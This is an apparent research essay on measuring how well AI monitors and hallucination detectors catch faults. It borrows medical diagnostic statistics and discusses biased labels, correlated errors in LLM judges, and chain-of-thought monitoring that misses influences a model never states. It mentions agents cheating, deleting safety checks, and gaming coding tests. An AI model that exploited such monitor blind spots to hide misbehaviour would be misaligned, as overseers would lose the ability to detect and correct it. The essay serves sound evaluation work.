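| Flagged | 120 | 490 | 610 |
| Not flagged | 8 | 931 | 939 |
| Total | 128 | 1,421 | 1,549 |

If the team calculates directly from this table, sensitivity is 120/128, or 93.8%, and specificity is 931/1,421, or 65.5%. The true values are 60% and 95%. The table includes every flagged transcript but only a tenth of the unflagged ones, so it leaves out most of the misses, which makes sensitivity too high, and most of the benign transcripts that the monitor correctly left alone, which makes specificity too low. The predictive value of 19.7% is still correct because it depends only on the flagged transcripts.

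The remedy is to count each reviewed unflagged transcript ten times, once for itself and nine times for the ones nobody read. The 8 misses become 80, the 931 benign transcripts become 9,310, and the true sensitivity and specificity return. In general, if f is the fraction of unflagged outputs that the team reviews,

estimated sensitivity = bad outputs among the flags / (bad outputs among the flags + bad outputs in the unflagged sample / f)

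Medical statisticians call this the Begg and Greenes correction. It assumes that, among outputs with the same monitor result, selection for review does not depend on true status. A random draw guarantees this, but reviewers who choose what to read may find too many misses or too few. If user complaints lead them to 40 of the 80 misses while they still read 939 transcripts, weighting by ten gives an estimated 400 misses and a sensitivity of 23%. If they prefer short, simple transcripts and find only 4 misses, the estimated sensitivity is 75%.

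The reviewed transcripts alone can't show which of these has happened, because the information needed to test the assumption is by definition missing, as de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues explain in *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*. They advise researchers to record everything that might have influenced which cases got the reference test. For an AI monitor, that includes its score, because reviewers who look at unflagged outputs may well start with those just below the threshold. With these records, researchers can use multiple imputation, which fills in each missing verdict several times from similar cases and combines the results. If unrecorded reasons probably mattered too, researchers can at least calculate how far the estimates would move under different assumptions.

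Even with a perfect random draw, multiplying a count of only 8 misses by ten gives an imprecise estimate. The 95% confidence interval for the count runs from about 3.5 to 15.8, or 35 to 158 misses among all the unflagged transcripts. Sensitivity could therefore be from about 43% to 78%. The unweighted calculation gives a much narrower interval, roughly 88% to 97%, which does not contain the true value.

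The correction does not fix the reviewer's mistakes either. The fallible reviewer from the earlier examples would label about 15 of the 939 as bad, and 9 of those would be false alarms. Weighting those 15 by ten gives a sensitivity of 37.4%, the same misleading figure that a full review by that person would give.

If nobody reviews any unflagged transcripts, sensitivity can't be estimated. The monitor could have missed anywhere from 0 to 9,390 bad transcripts, so its sensitivity could be anywhere from 100% down to 1.3%. Specificity is less affected when the fault is rare. Even if 5% of the unflagged transcripts were bad, specificity would be 94.8%, almost the same as the true 95%.

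Kohn and colleagues give an extreme medical example, a study of 1,366 children who had all had their appendix removed. The study compared pain in the lower right abdomen with what the surgeons found. The pain was present in 96% of the children with appendicitis and 95% of those without it, so its apparent sensitivity was 96% and its apparent specificity 5%. The symptom looks useless in these figures because children without the pain rarely get the operation, so the study left out most of them, whether or not they had appendicitis. Weighting can't correct for this, because nobody had checked a sample of the children who did not have surgery.

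### Different checks for flagged and unflagged outputs

Kohn and colleagues suggest including every child whom doctors evaluate for appendicitis, and following up those who don't have surgery to see whether they get worse. This provides outcomes for the children without surgery, but it can introduce differential verification bias. Mild appendicitis sometimes clears up without treatment, and in a child whose case would do so, the test counts as correct whatever its result. If the child has the pain and goes to surgery, the surgeon finds an inflamed appendix and the pain counts as a correct positive. If the child has no pain and stays home, the inflammation goes unnoticed and the absence of pain counts as a correct negative.

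The same could happen with AI agents if people read the flagged transcripts but count the unflagged ones as benign unless somebody later notices damage. If an agent deleted a safety check without causing visible harm, the monitor would then be scored as correct whether or not it flagged the transcript.

Kohn and colleagues estimate the effect in a study of 958 adults with elbow injuries. The test was whether the patient could fully straighten the elbow. The 647 who couldn't all had an X-ray. Of the 311 who could, 58 had an X-ray, which showed 2 fractures. The other 253 had only a follow-up, which found 3 with problems. If fractures were as common among the 253 as among the 58, the follow-up missed about 6. That would raise the number of fractures the test missed from 5 to 11, and lower the share of patients with a normal test who had no fracture from 98.4% to 96.5%.

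de Groot and colleagues reanalysed the full study, which also included children. They used the 181 patients who had a normal test and an X-ray anyway to apply the same correction as for partial verification. The share of normal tests that were right fell below the 97% needed to rule out a fracture. But those X-rays departed from the study's protocol, and a doctor who orders one against the protocol may have had a particular reason to suspect a fracture. If so, the corrected figure is too pessimistic.

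Monitor studies could have the same problem when people check the flags and a cheap model checks everything else. Suppose the people make no mistakes, and the model finds 20 of the 80 cases that the monitor missed. Whether the monitor looks better or worse than it is depends on how often the model wrongly labels a benign transcript as bad:

| Benign transcripts the model labels bad | Unflagged transcripts labelled bad | Apparent sensitivity |
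|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 20 | 85.7% |
| 0.64% | 80 | 60.0% |
| 1% | 113 | 51.5% |
| 2% | 206 | 36.8% |

Specificity stays within about 0.1 percentage points of 95% throughout. At a false-alarm rate of 0.64%, the sensitivity estimate happens to be exactly right, even though 60 of the 80 transcripts counted as misses are benign and 60 real misses were not found.

According to Kohn and colleagues, the size of the distortion depends on how often the test result decides which standard a patient gets and how often the two standards would disagree. A team can measure the disagreement by having people also review a random sample of the transcripts the cheap model checked. Without such a sample, it is better to report the results of the two checks separately, as de Groot and colleagues recommend for medical tests. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, for example, the team would report that people confirmed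 19.7% of flags and that the model labelled 1.2% of unflagged transcripts as bad. Both numbers describe what the team observed, but neither measures the monitor's sensitivity.

The two checks sometimes measure different things. De Groot and colleagues point out that examining the appendix under a microscope reveals even the slightest inflammation, while a follow-up shows whether the patient recovers without surgery, which may matter more to a doctor. "The agent tried to cheat" and "the agent caused damage" are also both reasonable definitions of a fault. A study that uses one for flagged outputs and the other for unflagged ones does not measure the monitor's accuracy under either definition.

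### Rechecking only the disagreements

Some teams have a reference label for every output but don't entirely trust the labels. In discrepant analysis, they recheck only the outputs on which the monitor and the label disagree, correct the labels, and recompute accuracy. This can seem like an easy way to improve the labels. Medical researchers argued about the method in the 1990s, when new chlamydia tests made it possible to detect tiny amounts of the bacterium's genetic material.

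As with whooping cough, the usual reference standard was a culture that misses many infections, so a new test's correct positive results could count as false positives. Researchers therefore ran a third test on samples that were positive on the new test but negative in culture, and reclassified the patient as infected if the third test was positive.

Hadgu (1996) objected in *The discrepancy in discrepant analysis* that the resulting estimates are biased upwards even when the third test is perfect. The transcript example shows why. Suppose the reference catches 70% of the misbehaviour, never labels a benign transcript as bad, and errs independently of the monitor. It labels 84 of the 120 flagged cases and 56 of the 80 unflagged cases as bad. A perfect recheck of every flagged transcript that the reference labelled benign then recovers the other 36 flagged cases.

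| | Before recheck | After recheck | True value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sensitivity | 60.0% | 68.2% | 60% |
| Specificity | 94.7% | 95.0% | 95% |
| Predictive value | 13.8% | 19.7% | 19.7% |

Sensitivity is exactly right before the recheck (84/140, or 60%) but too high afterwards (120/176, or about 68%). The recheck adds every case that the monitor caught but the reference missed. The 24 cases that both missed are not rechecked, so they stay out of the calculation.

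The other two measures improve, which is part of the defence of the method. Green and colleagues (1998) compared the bias of discrepant analysis with that of culture alone, under realistic conditions for chlamydia testing, in *Evaluation of bias in diagnostic-test sensitivity and specificity estimates*. They concluded that discrepant analysis biases specificity estimates only slightly, and generally less than culture alone does. They were much less confident about sensitivity, because the answer depends critically on whether culture ever gives a false positive.

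If the reference has a few false positives, rechecking can bring the estimate closer to the truth. When the reference also labels 1% of benign transcripts as bad, sensitivity before the recheck is again 37.4%. The same perfect recheck raises it to 45.6%, which is closer to the true 60%. Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999), in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, concluded more generally that discrepant analysis always raises the estimates, but that the raised estimates are not always further from the truth. Hadgu was therefore right that the method is biased, but the uncorrected figures are not necessarily better.

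Rechecking both kinds of disagreement can still overstate the monitor's sensitivity. In the same example, this would also correct the 93 benign transcripts that the reference alone had labelled bad, and sensitivity would rise to 69.0%, which is again too high. After a perfect recheck of all disagreements, the only wrong labels left are those on which the monitor and the reference made the same mistake, and every one of these counts in the monitor's favour. The overstatement grows with the number of errors they share. In the earlier example where incriminating wording misled both the monitor and the reviewer, perfectly resolving every disagreement would raise apparent sensitivity from 75.0% to 85.1%.

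The solution is to recheck some of the agreements as well. Hawkins and colleagues illustrate this with 3,000 invented specimens, divided into four groups by their results on the new test and the reference. The new test's apparent sensitivity is 90%. They recheck 200 specimens from each group with a perfect test, weight the results by group size, and estimate the sensitivity at 95.6%. With the same numbers, rechecking only the specimens positive on the new test and negative on the reference would give 91.1%, and rechecking both kinds of disagreement would give 98.6%. Their method does not require the errors to be independent, because it measures the shared errors directly.

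When faults are rare, the sample of agreements has to be large. In the transcript example, the monitor and the reference agree that 9,241 transcripts are benign, and only 24 of these contain misbehaviour.

Medical researchers continued to use discrepant analysis despite the criticism. In *Evaluation of the performance of nucleic acid amplification tests*, Rönn, Mc Grath-Lone and colleagues (2019) found that six of the nine studies of chlamydia and gonorrhoea tests they reviewed had used it. The reviewed studies defined infection by combining several tests, often at several sites in the body. This uses more evidence than a single culture, but Rönn and colleagues rated the definition at high risk of bias in all but one study, because it was unclear or included the specimens under evaluation.

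Benchmark cleaning can repeat the mistake by favoring the detector used to choose which labels to check. Suppose researchers run detector A over a benchmark and correctly relabel every item on which it disagrees with the existing label. Detector B has the same true sensitivity (60%) and specificity (95%) as A, and its errors are independent of A's and of the label's. If the original labels came from the reviewer with 70% sensitivity and 99% specificity, both detectors have an apparent sensitivity of 37.4% before cleaning. After cleaning, A's apparent sensitivity is 69.0% and B's is 58.5%.

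The cleaning improved the labels, and B's score is now nearly right. But A appears to be ten points better than B, even though the two are equally good, because the remaining wrong labels all match A's outputs. A third detector that shares A's blind spots, perhaps because it uses the same underlying model, would get some of the same advantage.

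## The case for labels made by language models

Estimating how much a monitor misses takes many correct labels, especially when faults are rare, and people produce labels slowly. For the hallucination benchmark *OpenHalDet*, Li and colleagues needed labels for at least 27,000 responses from one model on just seven of their 17 datasets. Having four people rate each response would have required over 100,000 ratings. According to *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), model judges are cheaper and faster than people, and strong ones have matched human preferences on general chat tasks over 80% of the time.

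People also disagree with each other. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) showed researchers 400 pairs of responses and asked them to pick the better one in each pair or call a tie. They excluded one of the three annotators for poor quality, and the other two agreed on only 66.5% of the pairs.

The strongest argument for model judges is that they can see the reference answer. A hallucination detector has to guess whether an answer is true, while the judge only has to decide whether two short texts mean the same thing. That task is much easier, so the judge should make few mistakes, and those mistakes should have little to do with how the detector works. If so, it may not matter much that both are language models.

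### How the scoring method changes the ranking

The best evidence for this view comes from Santilli and colleagues. They tested eight uncertainty methods on answers from four models to questions from four datasets, and changed only how they decided whether an answer was correct. The seven ways they tried included word overlap, similarity between numerical representations, and two model judges. One judge was a prompted Qwen2.5-72B, and the other was AlignScore, a smaller model trained to check whether two texts are consistent.

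Changing the scoring changed the ranking of the uncertainty methods, and answer length was an important reason. The simplest method multiplies the probabilities the model gave each word. If every word has a probability of 0.9, a ten-word answer gets 0.35 and a twenty-word answer gets 0.12, so longer answers look riskier. Word overlap also penalises length. If the reference answer is "Paris", ROUGE-L F1, a common overlap score, gives "It is Paris" 0.5 and "The capital of France is Paris" only 0.29. The second answer is correct, but a threshold of 0.3 marks it wrong, so the uncertainty method scores better for rating it risky.

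Santilli and colleagues showed the effect directly by using answer length as an uncertainty score. It was competitive with actual uncertainty methods when the labels came from word overlap or numerical similarity, but ranked last when they came from language model judges.

They then had four people rate each of 450 answers. The model judges agreed with these raters more than the other scoring methods did. Some of those other methods agreed with the raters no more than chance would predict, because a badly chosen threshold gave almost every answer the same label.

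Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, also found that crude scoring can lead to bad decisions. They used exact matching with the reference answer to choose rules for turning a model's stated confidence into a probability. Exact matching rejected 42% of the correct answers in their test, and the rules it favoured were too cautious. With a threshold of 0.8, these rules accepted 57 fewer correct answers per 100 than the model's raw confidence did, and rejected only 8 more wrong ones. The loss was much smaller on a fresh set of questions and could have been due to chance.

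Model judges are clearly better than word overlap. In Santilli and colleagues' study, human raters' agreement with the judge shows that it compares texts much as people do. But the raters were told to ignore their own knowledge and decide only whether the answer meant the same as the reference, so the check couldn't catch errors in the references. All 450 answers also came from a Qwen model, and the prompted judge was a Qwen model too, so the check can't show whether the judge treats answers from related models differently.

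### A benchmark built on model judges

*OpenHalDet* extends the approach beyond short factual questions to summaries, mathematics, code and the use of software tools. GPT-4o-mini receives the task, the acceptable answers, any known wrong answers and the model's response. It labels the response as correct, a hallucination or an abstention. Li and colleagues exclude abstentions from the accuracy figures.

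They describe these labels as consistent and scalable "rather than a final human-certified factuality judgment". They also warn that a correct response may get the wrong label if the references don't cover it.

Labels made by a language model can also skew comparisons between detectors. Some detectors are activation probes trained on GPT-4o-mini's labels and then scored against the same model's labels. If GPT-4o-mini regularly rejects a certain kind of correct answer, a probe can learn to do the same and raise its measured accuracy. Semantic entropy can't gain this advantage because it needs no training. On question answering with Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained this way (SAPLMA) had an AUROC of 81.0%, and semantic entropy had 62.5%. Most of that gap is probably real, because MIND, which also reads activations but trains without GPT-4o-mini's labels, reached 77.5%. Santilli and colleagues likewise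 trained one of their probes on labels from the Qwen judge.

Another reason for some caution about the weakest results in *OpenHalDet* is that Li and colleagues use the test set to decide whether a detector's high or low scores count as risky. A detector that does worse than chance can therefore appear better than chance, and no AUROC in their main table is below 50%.

### Why high agreement with people is not enough

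Santilli and colleagues concede that shared errors could make an uncertainty method look more accurate than it is when the same model judges the answers and forms part of the method. They expect the effect to be limited because judges make few errors. But even a few errors can matter a lot if they all go in the same direction.

*Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal question answering, gives enough detail to work out an example. Its model judge agreed with people on 88.3% of GPT-4o's answers. For every 1,000 answers, the verdicts were:

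| | People: correct | People: incorrect |
|---|---:|---:|
| Judge: correct | 612 | 9 |
| Judge: incorrect | 108 | 271 |

In nearly all the disagreements, the judge rejected an answer that people accepted. Some of these answers were consistent with the facts but underspecified. A hallucination detector may well flag vague answers too.

Suppose the people are right, and a detector flags 60% of the incorrect answers and 20% of the correct ones. If its flags are unrelated to the judge's mistakes, its apparent sensitivity is 48.6% and its apparent specificity is 79.4%. If it flags all 108 answers that the judge wrongly rejected, they become 71.4% and 93.3%. The judge agrees with people 88.3% of the time in both cases, so a researcher can't tell from that figure whether the detector looks better or worse than it is.

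The problem is worse when misbehaviour is rare. In the 10,000-transcript example, a judge that finds all the misbehaviour but labels 1% of the benign transcripts as bad still labels about 99% of all transcripts correctly. Yet when measured against those labels, the monitor's sensitivity appears to be 42% if its errors are independent of the judge's, and 73% if it flags every benign transcript that the judge mislabels.

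To know which of these is happening, a team has to compare the judge's errors with the monitor's, case by case. If it can't, it can look at how often language models make the same mistakes in general.

### How often different models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so random wrong answers would match a third of the time. On the other leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the rate was 42%, against 13% by chance.

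Models from the same company tended to choose the same wrong answer more often, but so did pairs of accurate models with no obvious connection. Google's Text Unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although neither company has said the models are related.

Kim and colleagues then used the answers of one model, the judge, as the answer key for the others. This made models less accurate than the judge look better than they were, especially if they came from the judge's company, because wrong answers counted as correct when they matched the judge's. The same method made models more accurate than the judge look worse.

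Newer models still tend to make the same errors as each other. Hossain and colleagues tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of responses where the better one was known. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

Suppose a monitor and a judge are each right about 92% of outputs and their errors have that correlation. The judge would then mark about 60% of the monitor's mistakes as correct, and the monitor would appear to be 93.5% accurate, slightly better than it is. If their errors were independent, the monitor would appear to be only 85.3% accurate.

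A judge that is less similar to the monitor can still be a worse choice if it is less accurate. In the same study, errors by frontier models and by small open-weight models had a correlation of only 0.07. But the small models were right 66% of the time, and labels from a judge like that would make the 92% monitor look about 65% accurate.

Several judges can also be wrong together. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, less than the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. Even when all the judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right in practically every such case.

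People share errors too, though apparently fewer. Human panels were worth between four and six independent votes, by the same measure that makes the nine judges worth about two. This comparison somewhat favours people, because the "right" answer was the one most of 100 human annotators had chosen.

These studies mostly compare models doing the same task with the same information. None of them measures how strongly a monitor's errors correlate with those of a judge that has the reference answer, and that correlation could be much lower.

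### Judges that favour related models

A judge may also be too lenient towards text from its own model or a related one, which can lower or raise the monitor's score. If the judge accepts a related model's wrong answers, a monitor's correct flags on them count as false alarms. If the monitor accepts the same wrong answers, its score is higher than it should be. This is most likely when the writer, the monitor and the judge are all related.

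This favouritism is hard to measure because a model's own answers may simply be better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) addresses this by comparing each judge's scores with separate judgments of quality. Awuni and colleagues instead compared how different judges treated the same responses. Judges from four families of open-weight models (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) compared responses from every pair of families, in both orders. This gave 9,312 judgments, and no judge assessed its own output. Each family's responses got more support from that family's judge than from the other three, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points (6.7 on average).

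Judges probably favour responses from their own model family because they prefer text they find predictable. They assigned about twice the probability per word to responses from their own family. Adjusting for predictability reduced the estimated family effect by 61%, although Awuni and colleagues don't claim that this proves the cause. This is a concern for hallucination detection because many uncertainty scores also rate predictable text as safe. If the judge is related to the model that wrote an answer, the judge and the detector could both favour the answer because its wording is predictable.

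The effect varies between models. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges favoured their own families after controlling for quality, but Llama and Mistral judges did not. The effect was also smallest for Llama in Awuni and colleagues' study.

Hiding the models' names does little to reduce a judge's preference for its own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every medical judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges ranked it, and revealing the names reduced this preference by only about 8%. Removing the writing style seems more effective. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models judge sets of story constraints chosen from a shared list, so there was no prose to recognise. The preference disappeared when the models judged blind. A judge that sees only a short extracted answer may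 therefore be safer than one that reads the whole response, though neither study tested this.

### What the judge knows that the monitor does not

The argument for model judges is strongest when the judge has evidence from outside the output, such as a reference answer, a source document or a test result. A judge that only rereads what the monitor read lacks this advantage.

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) used both kinds of label in *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models*. They planted misleading hints in multiple-choice questions, such as a claim that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. They had GPT-5-nano read each model's reasoning to judge whether the model admitted using the hint. The reasoning is the right evidence for that question, even though the monitor read it too. They chose GPT-5-nano partly because it agreed with other judges, but models that misread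 the same passages would also agree. The reasoning can't settle whether the hint changed the answer, so that label needed other evidence. They compared the model's answers with and without the hint, which required no judge.

A judge given the reference answer may not use it. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced reference answers with wrong ones and told the judges to grade by the reference provided. On science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8% when the replacements were random answers of the same type. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-72B, the judge that Santilli and colleagues used, fell from 93.9% to 69.8% on one of the datasets in their study. Accuracy hardly changed when the replacement matched the answer the judge would have given itself.

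The experiment shows that a judge's own beliefs can override the reference, even if rejecting an absurd reference seems reasonable. A monitor built on a similar model may have the same beliefs. Newer judges seem to do better, since GPT-5 never lost more than 2.8 percentage points. *Task Matters* (2025) warns that the problem could be worse in GPT-5.2, but its evidence comes from tests of how that model answers questions when given conflicting information, not from tests of it as a judge.

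References can also be incomplete or out of date. In the question-answering benchmark that Feng and colleagues used, about 30% of the answers marked incorrect were factually correct. They looked closely at 26 such answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, judges with only the references scored these answers 0.29 to 0.34 on average, while judges that also had retrieved facts scored them 0.65 to 0.78.

The grader FactForm accepts any answer that matches a reference and checks the rest against a short note based on Wikipedia. It writes the note from the question alone, so the answer can't influence which facts it finds. If the note doesn't settle whether the answer is correct, the grader relies on the model's own knowledge, which could reintroduce errors shared with a monitor.

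To test FactForm, Feng and colleagues had people look up the facts for 400 of 998 new answers. These were all 167 answers on which FactForm disagreed with any of three ordinary judges and a random sample of the rest, weighted to represent the whole set. This avoids the flaw in discrepant analysis, because people also checked some of the answers on which the graders agreed. FactForm's average error was 7.7%, against 11.2% for the best ordinary judge. It rejected fewer correct answers than that judge (8.2% against 19.8%) but accepted more wrong ones (7.3% against 2.7%).

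For code, tests are often better evidence than any reference text. The two programming datasets in *OpenHalDet* include tests that show whether a program works, but the benchmark still takes its labels from GPT-4o-mini, which reads the code without running it.

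## The case for labels fixed without the monitor

Running those tests would label each program without relying on anyone's opinion of the code, and the monitor could not affect the labels. Medical researchers who study diagnostic tests also want every reference standard to be independent of the index test, which is the test being evaluated. According to Kohn and colleagues, a positive index test should have no role in deciding who has the disease.

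Researchers can follow this rule with AI monitors in two main ways. One is blind review, in which reviewers don't see the monitor's score or, where possible, the signal it reads. The other is to construct cases, for example by altering an input, planting an error or checking an outcome by running code.

### Blind review

A reviewer who knows the monitor's verdicts could easily read flagged AI transcripts more carefully than the others. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, a review of bias in imaging research, warns of a similar effect with scans, where a positive index test may lead readers to search the reference images more carefully for disease.

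In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the labels come from a system closely related to the monitor. Their benchmark, TRIVIA+, contains questions that models answered from a supplied document. An answer counts as a hallucination if the document contradicts or does not support it. Chen and colleagues scored several detectors against human labels, and then against labels from a model judge that agreed with the human labels on 74.9% of answers.

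| Detector | Accuracy against human labels | Accuracy against the judge's labels |
|---|---:|---:|
| The judge's prompt with three examples added | 73.8% | 93.0% |
| The same prompt after automatic rewriting | 71.8% | 91.3% |
| SelfCheckGPT, which compares repeated answers | 75.7% | 74.7% |
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned on human labels | 72.7% | 68.5% |

All four detectors score within four percentage points of each other against the human labels. Against the judge's labels, the two variants of the judge score about 19 points higher and the other two score slightly lower. Those other two probably also share some of the judge's errors. If SelfCheckGPT's errors were unrelated to the judge's, SelfCheckGPT and the judge would agree on only about 63% of answers.

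Medical researchers often break the rule themselves. *Early-Onset Neonatal Sepsis* reviewed 18 studies of procalcitonin, a blood test for infection in newborns. In 10 of them, the reference standard included the older test that procalcitonin was being compared with, which favours the older test. Only 2 of the 18 reported whether the people interpreting one test knew the results of the others.

When no single test can establish a diagnosis, researchers often ask a panel of experts to decide. *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research* (Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 81 studies that did this. Of the 53 that reported what the panel could see, 21 showed the panel everything and 32 withheld at least one test result. Of those 32, 23 withheld the result of the index test, which is the test being evaluated.

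*Diagnostic Accuracy of 123I-Meta-Iodobenzylguanidine Myocardial Scintigraphy in Dementia with Lewy Bodies* tested a heart scan for diagnosing this dementia and shows how strict blinding can work. Three specialists made the diagnosis without ever seeing the heart scan. They could do so because they had plenty of other evidence: cognitive tests, psychiatric assessments, brain MRI results and the opinion local doctors had formed before the scan.

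Sometimes the index test is among the best evidence available. Researchers have debated what to do about this at least since *When should we remain blind and when should our eyes remain open* (2002). *METRIC (MREnterography or ulTRasound in Crohn's disease)*, the protocol for a trial comparing two kinds of bowel scan, notes that a panel that sees the scans may give them too much weight and make them look too accurate, while a panel that doesn't see them may get the diagnosis wrong. Bertens and colleagues raise the same two concerns.

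Waiting for a later diagnosis doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. *Optimizing the use of expert panel reference diagnoses in diagnostic studies* points out that doctors who diagnose dementia at follow-up often use the biomarkers under study, and that many reports don't make clear whether the doctors had seen the results. An AI incident report has the same weakness if its writer started from the monitor's flag.

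A reviewer can easily work without seeing a chain-of-thought monitor's score, but hiding the monitor's signal means hiding the model's reasoning as well. Suppose a reviewer of the 10,000 transcripts sees only the actions and final answers. The reviewer catches 50% of the misbehaviour instead of 70% and clears 98% of the benign transcripts instead of 99%, but makes errors that are independent of the monitor's. The monitor's apparent sensitivity is then 23.6%, compared with a true value of 60%. It was 75.0% in the earlier example, where incriminating wording misled both the reviewer and the monitor.

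Neither estimate is good. The blind one is further from the truth, but the direction of its error is known. If the errors really are independent, the monitor's true sensitivity must be at least as high as the blind estimate, whereas the other estimate, 75.0%, could be too high or too low.

Bertens and colleagues suggest a compromise called staged unblinding. The panel makes a diagnosis without the index test, then sees the result and makes another. The difference shows how much the index test affected the labels, although the truth may lie outside the two estimates. Only two of the studies they reviewed had done this, and the METRIC researchers considered such approaches impractical for a large trial. Staged unblinding should be easier with AI transcripts, since a reviewer can record a verdict on the actions and then read the reasoning.

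### Cases whose status is known from how they were made

Constructed cases can avoid the choice between a blind reviewer and a well-informed one. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) uses them to test whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its medical diagnoses.

They gave Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, records of patients with 22 attributes, such as age, sex and laboratory values. The model had to say which of ten thyroid conditions the patient had. To measure the influence of the patient's sex, they deleted the sentence that stated it and compared the model's answers with and without that sentence, sampling up to 2,000 answers for each version. If a is the share of answers that are correct with the sentence and b is the share without it, then

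minimum share of correct answers influenced = (a − b) / a

For example, suppose the model is right 50% of the time with the sentence and 40% without it. Other evidence can account for at most 40 of every 50 correct answers, so the patient's sex must have influenced at least the other 10, or 20%. The true share could be higher, because the model might rely on the patient's sex in all 50 even though it would have got 40 of them right without it.

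Bürger and colleagues calculated this only for patients where the sentence raised the share of correct answers by more than 8 percentage points. Among these patients, sex influenced at least 19% of correct answers on average, and another entry, a query about whether the patient was taking the hormone thyroxine, influenced at least 24%. A model judge then read each chain of thought and almost never found that the model had used the attribute in its reasoning, beyond repeating it from the record.

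The judge is in effect the monitor here, and its mistakes can't change the estimate of influence, which comes entirely from the answers. Dividing the share of correct answers in which the judge flags the influence by the minimum share influenced gives an upper limit on the judge's sensitivity, because the calculation counts every influence the judge flags as real and assumes the fewest possible influenced answers. For both attributes, this limit was close to zero. Careless labeling probably wasn't the only reason, since the judge agreed with the researchers' own labels on 93% to 95% of a hand-checked sample.

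The model may have settled on its answer before writing the reasoning. To rule this out, Bürger and colleagues used only cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis without reasoning first. For one of the ten conditions, they also kept the reasoning from the version without the patient's sex and restored the sentence stating it just as the model settled on an answer, which produced only about 7% of the full effect. The patient's sex therefore seems to have acted mainly through the reasoning, even though it wasn't presented there as a reason. The second test used only 13 patients.

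The method gives a rate of influence, but it can't label individual transcripts, because a model's answers vary from run to run. Suppose a model picks one option 70% of the time and another 30%, whatever the prompt says about an irrelevant detail. Two runs will differ 42% of the time. If researchers counted every switch as influence, they would wrongly record a miss when a monitor correctly found none. Duzan and Cooper Stickland's labels for individual switches avoid this problem only if the models' choices were fairly stable.

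The method also can't measure specificity. When the model gives a wrong answer, the patient's sex may have pushed it towards that answer, so nobody can say which transcripts were free of influence. A monitor that reported influence every time would get a perfect score.

It is also unclear how much these results tell us about misbehaviour. Normal laboratory values can differ between men and women, so the model may have used the patient's sex properly without mentioning it. Bürger and colleagues expect monitoring to work better when the behaviour takes a lot of consecutive reasoning, as planning an elaborate cheat might.

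Researchers can plant errors by altering words in a good answer or by asking a model to write a wrong one. This seems to give more direct labels, because the researchers know which outputs they changed. Chen and colleagues argue that it gives only an "illusion of control". A model may fail to produce the error it was asked for, and the supposedly good answers may already contain errors.

Labels for some faults are more reliable in coding tasks, because running a program shows whether it passes its tests. It doesn't show whether the model meant to cheat. Guan and colleagues avoid this problem by using coding tasks that cannot be passed honestly.

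### Spectrum bias

Even perfect labels can give misleading accuracy estimates if the test cases are unrepresentative. Suppose a team labels every transcript correctly but tests the monitor from the incriminating-wording example only on obvious cheating and on ordinary, unsuspicious transcripts. The monitor flags 108 of the 120 obvious cases and 90 of the 9,300 unsuspicious ones. Its apparent sensitivity is 90% and its apparent specificity is 99%, while the true values are 60% and 95%.

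The same mistake occurs in medicine, where Kohn and colleagues describe it as comparing the "sickest of the sick" with the "wellest of the well". The heart failure study discussed earlier avoided it. Of the 842 patients without acute heart failure, 72 had a chronic heart problem but were short of breath for another reason, such as bronchitis. These patients tended to have high levels of the substance the blood test measures. The test's specificity was 76% with them included and would have been about 82% without them. Emergency doctors have to deal with such patients, so the lower figure is the relevant one.

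Leaving out unclear cases can have a similar effect. Kohn and colleagues compare studies in which emergency doctors used ultrasound to look for blood clots in the leg. Two studies, with 146 patients in total, reported a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 95%, but may have excluded ambiguous scans. A third, with 183 patients, required the doctors to decide on every scan and reported a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 89%. An AI benchmark that drops every output on which the annotators disagree could inflate accuracy in the same way.

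Researchers who construct cases also choose how common the fault is, so the predictive value may not carry over to real use. One study that Kohn and colleagues criticise reported a predictive value of 83% for three classic symptoms of an abscess near the spine, but the researchers had chosen their patients so that a third had one. If 1% of patients with spine pain had an abscess, the predictive value would be about 9%.

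Results on hallucination benchmarks suggest that spectrum bias can be severe. HaluEval, an older benchmark, contains wrong answers that researchers asked a model to write. Chen and colleagues compared it with RAGTruth and their own TRIVIA+, in which models made mistakes without being told to. Mistral-7B, fine-tuned for each benchmark, had an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.996 on HaluEval, but only 0.671 on RAGTruth and 0.663 on TRIVIA+.

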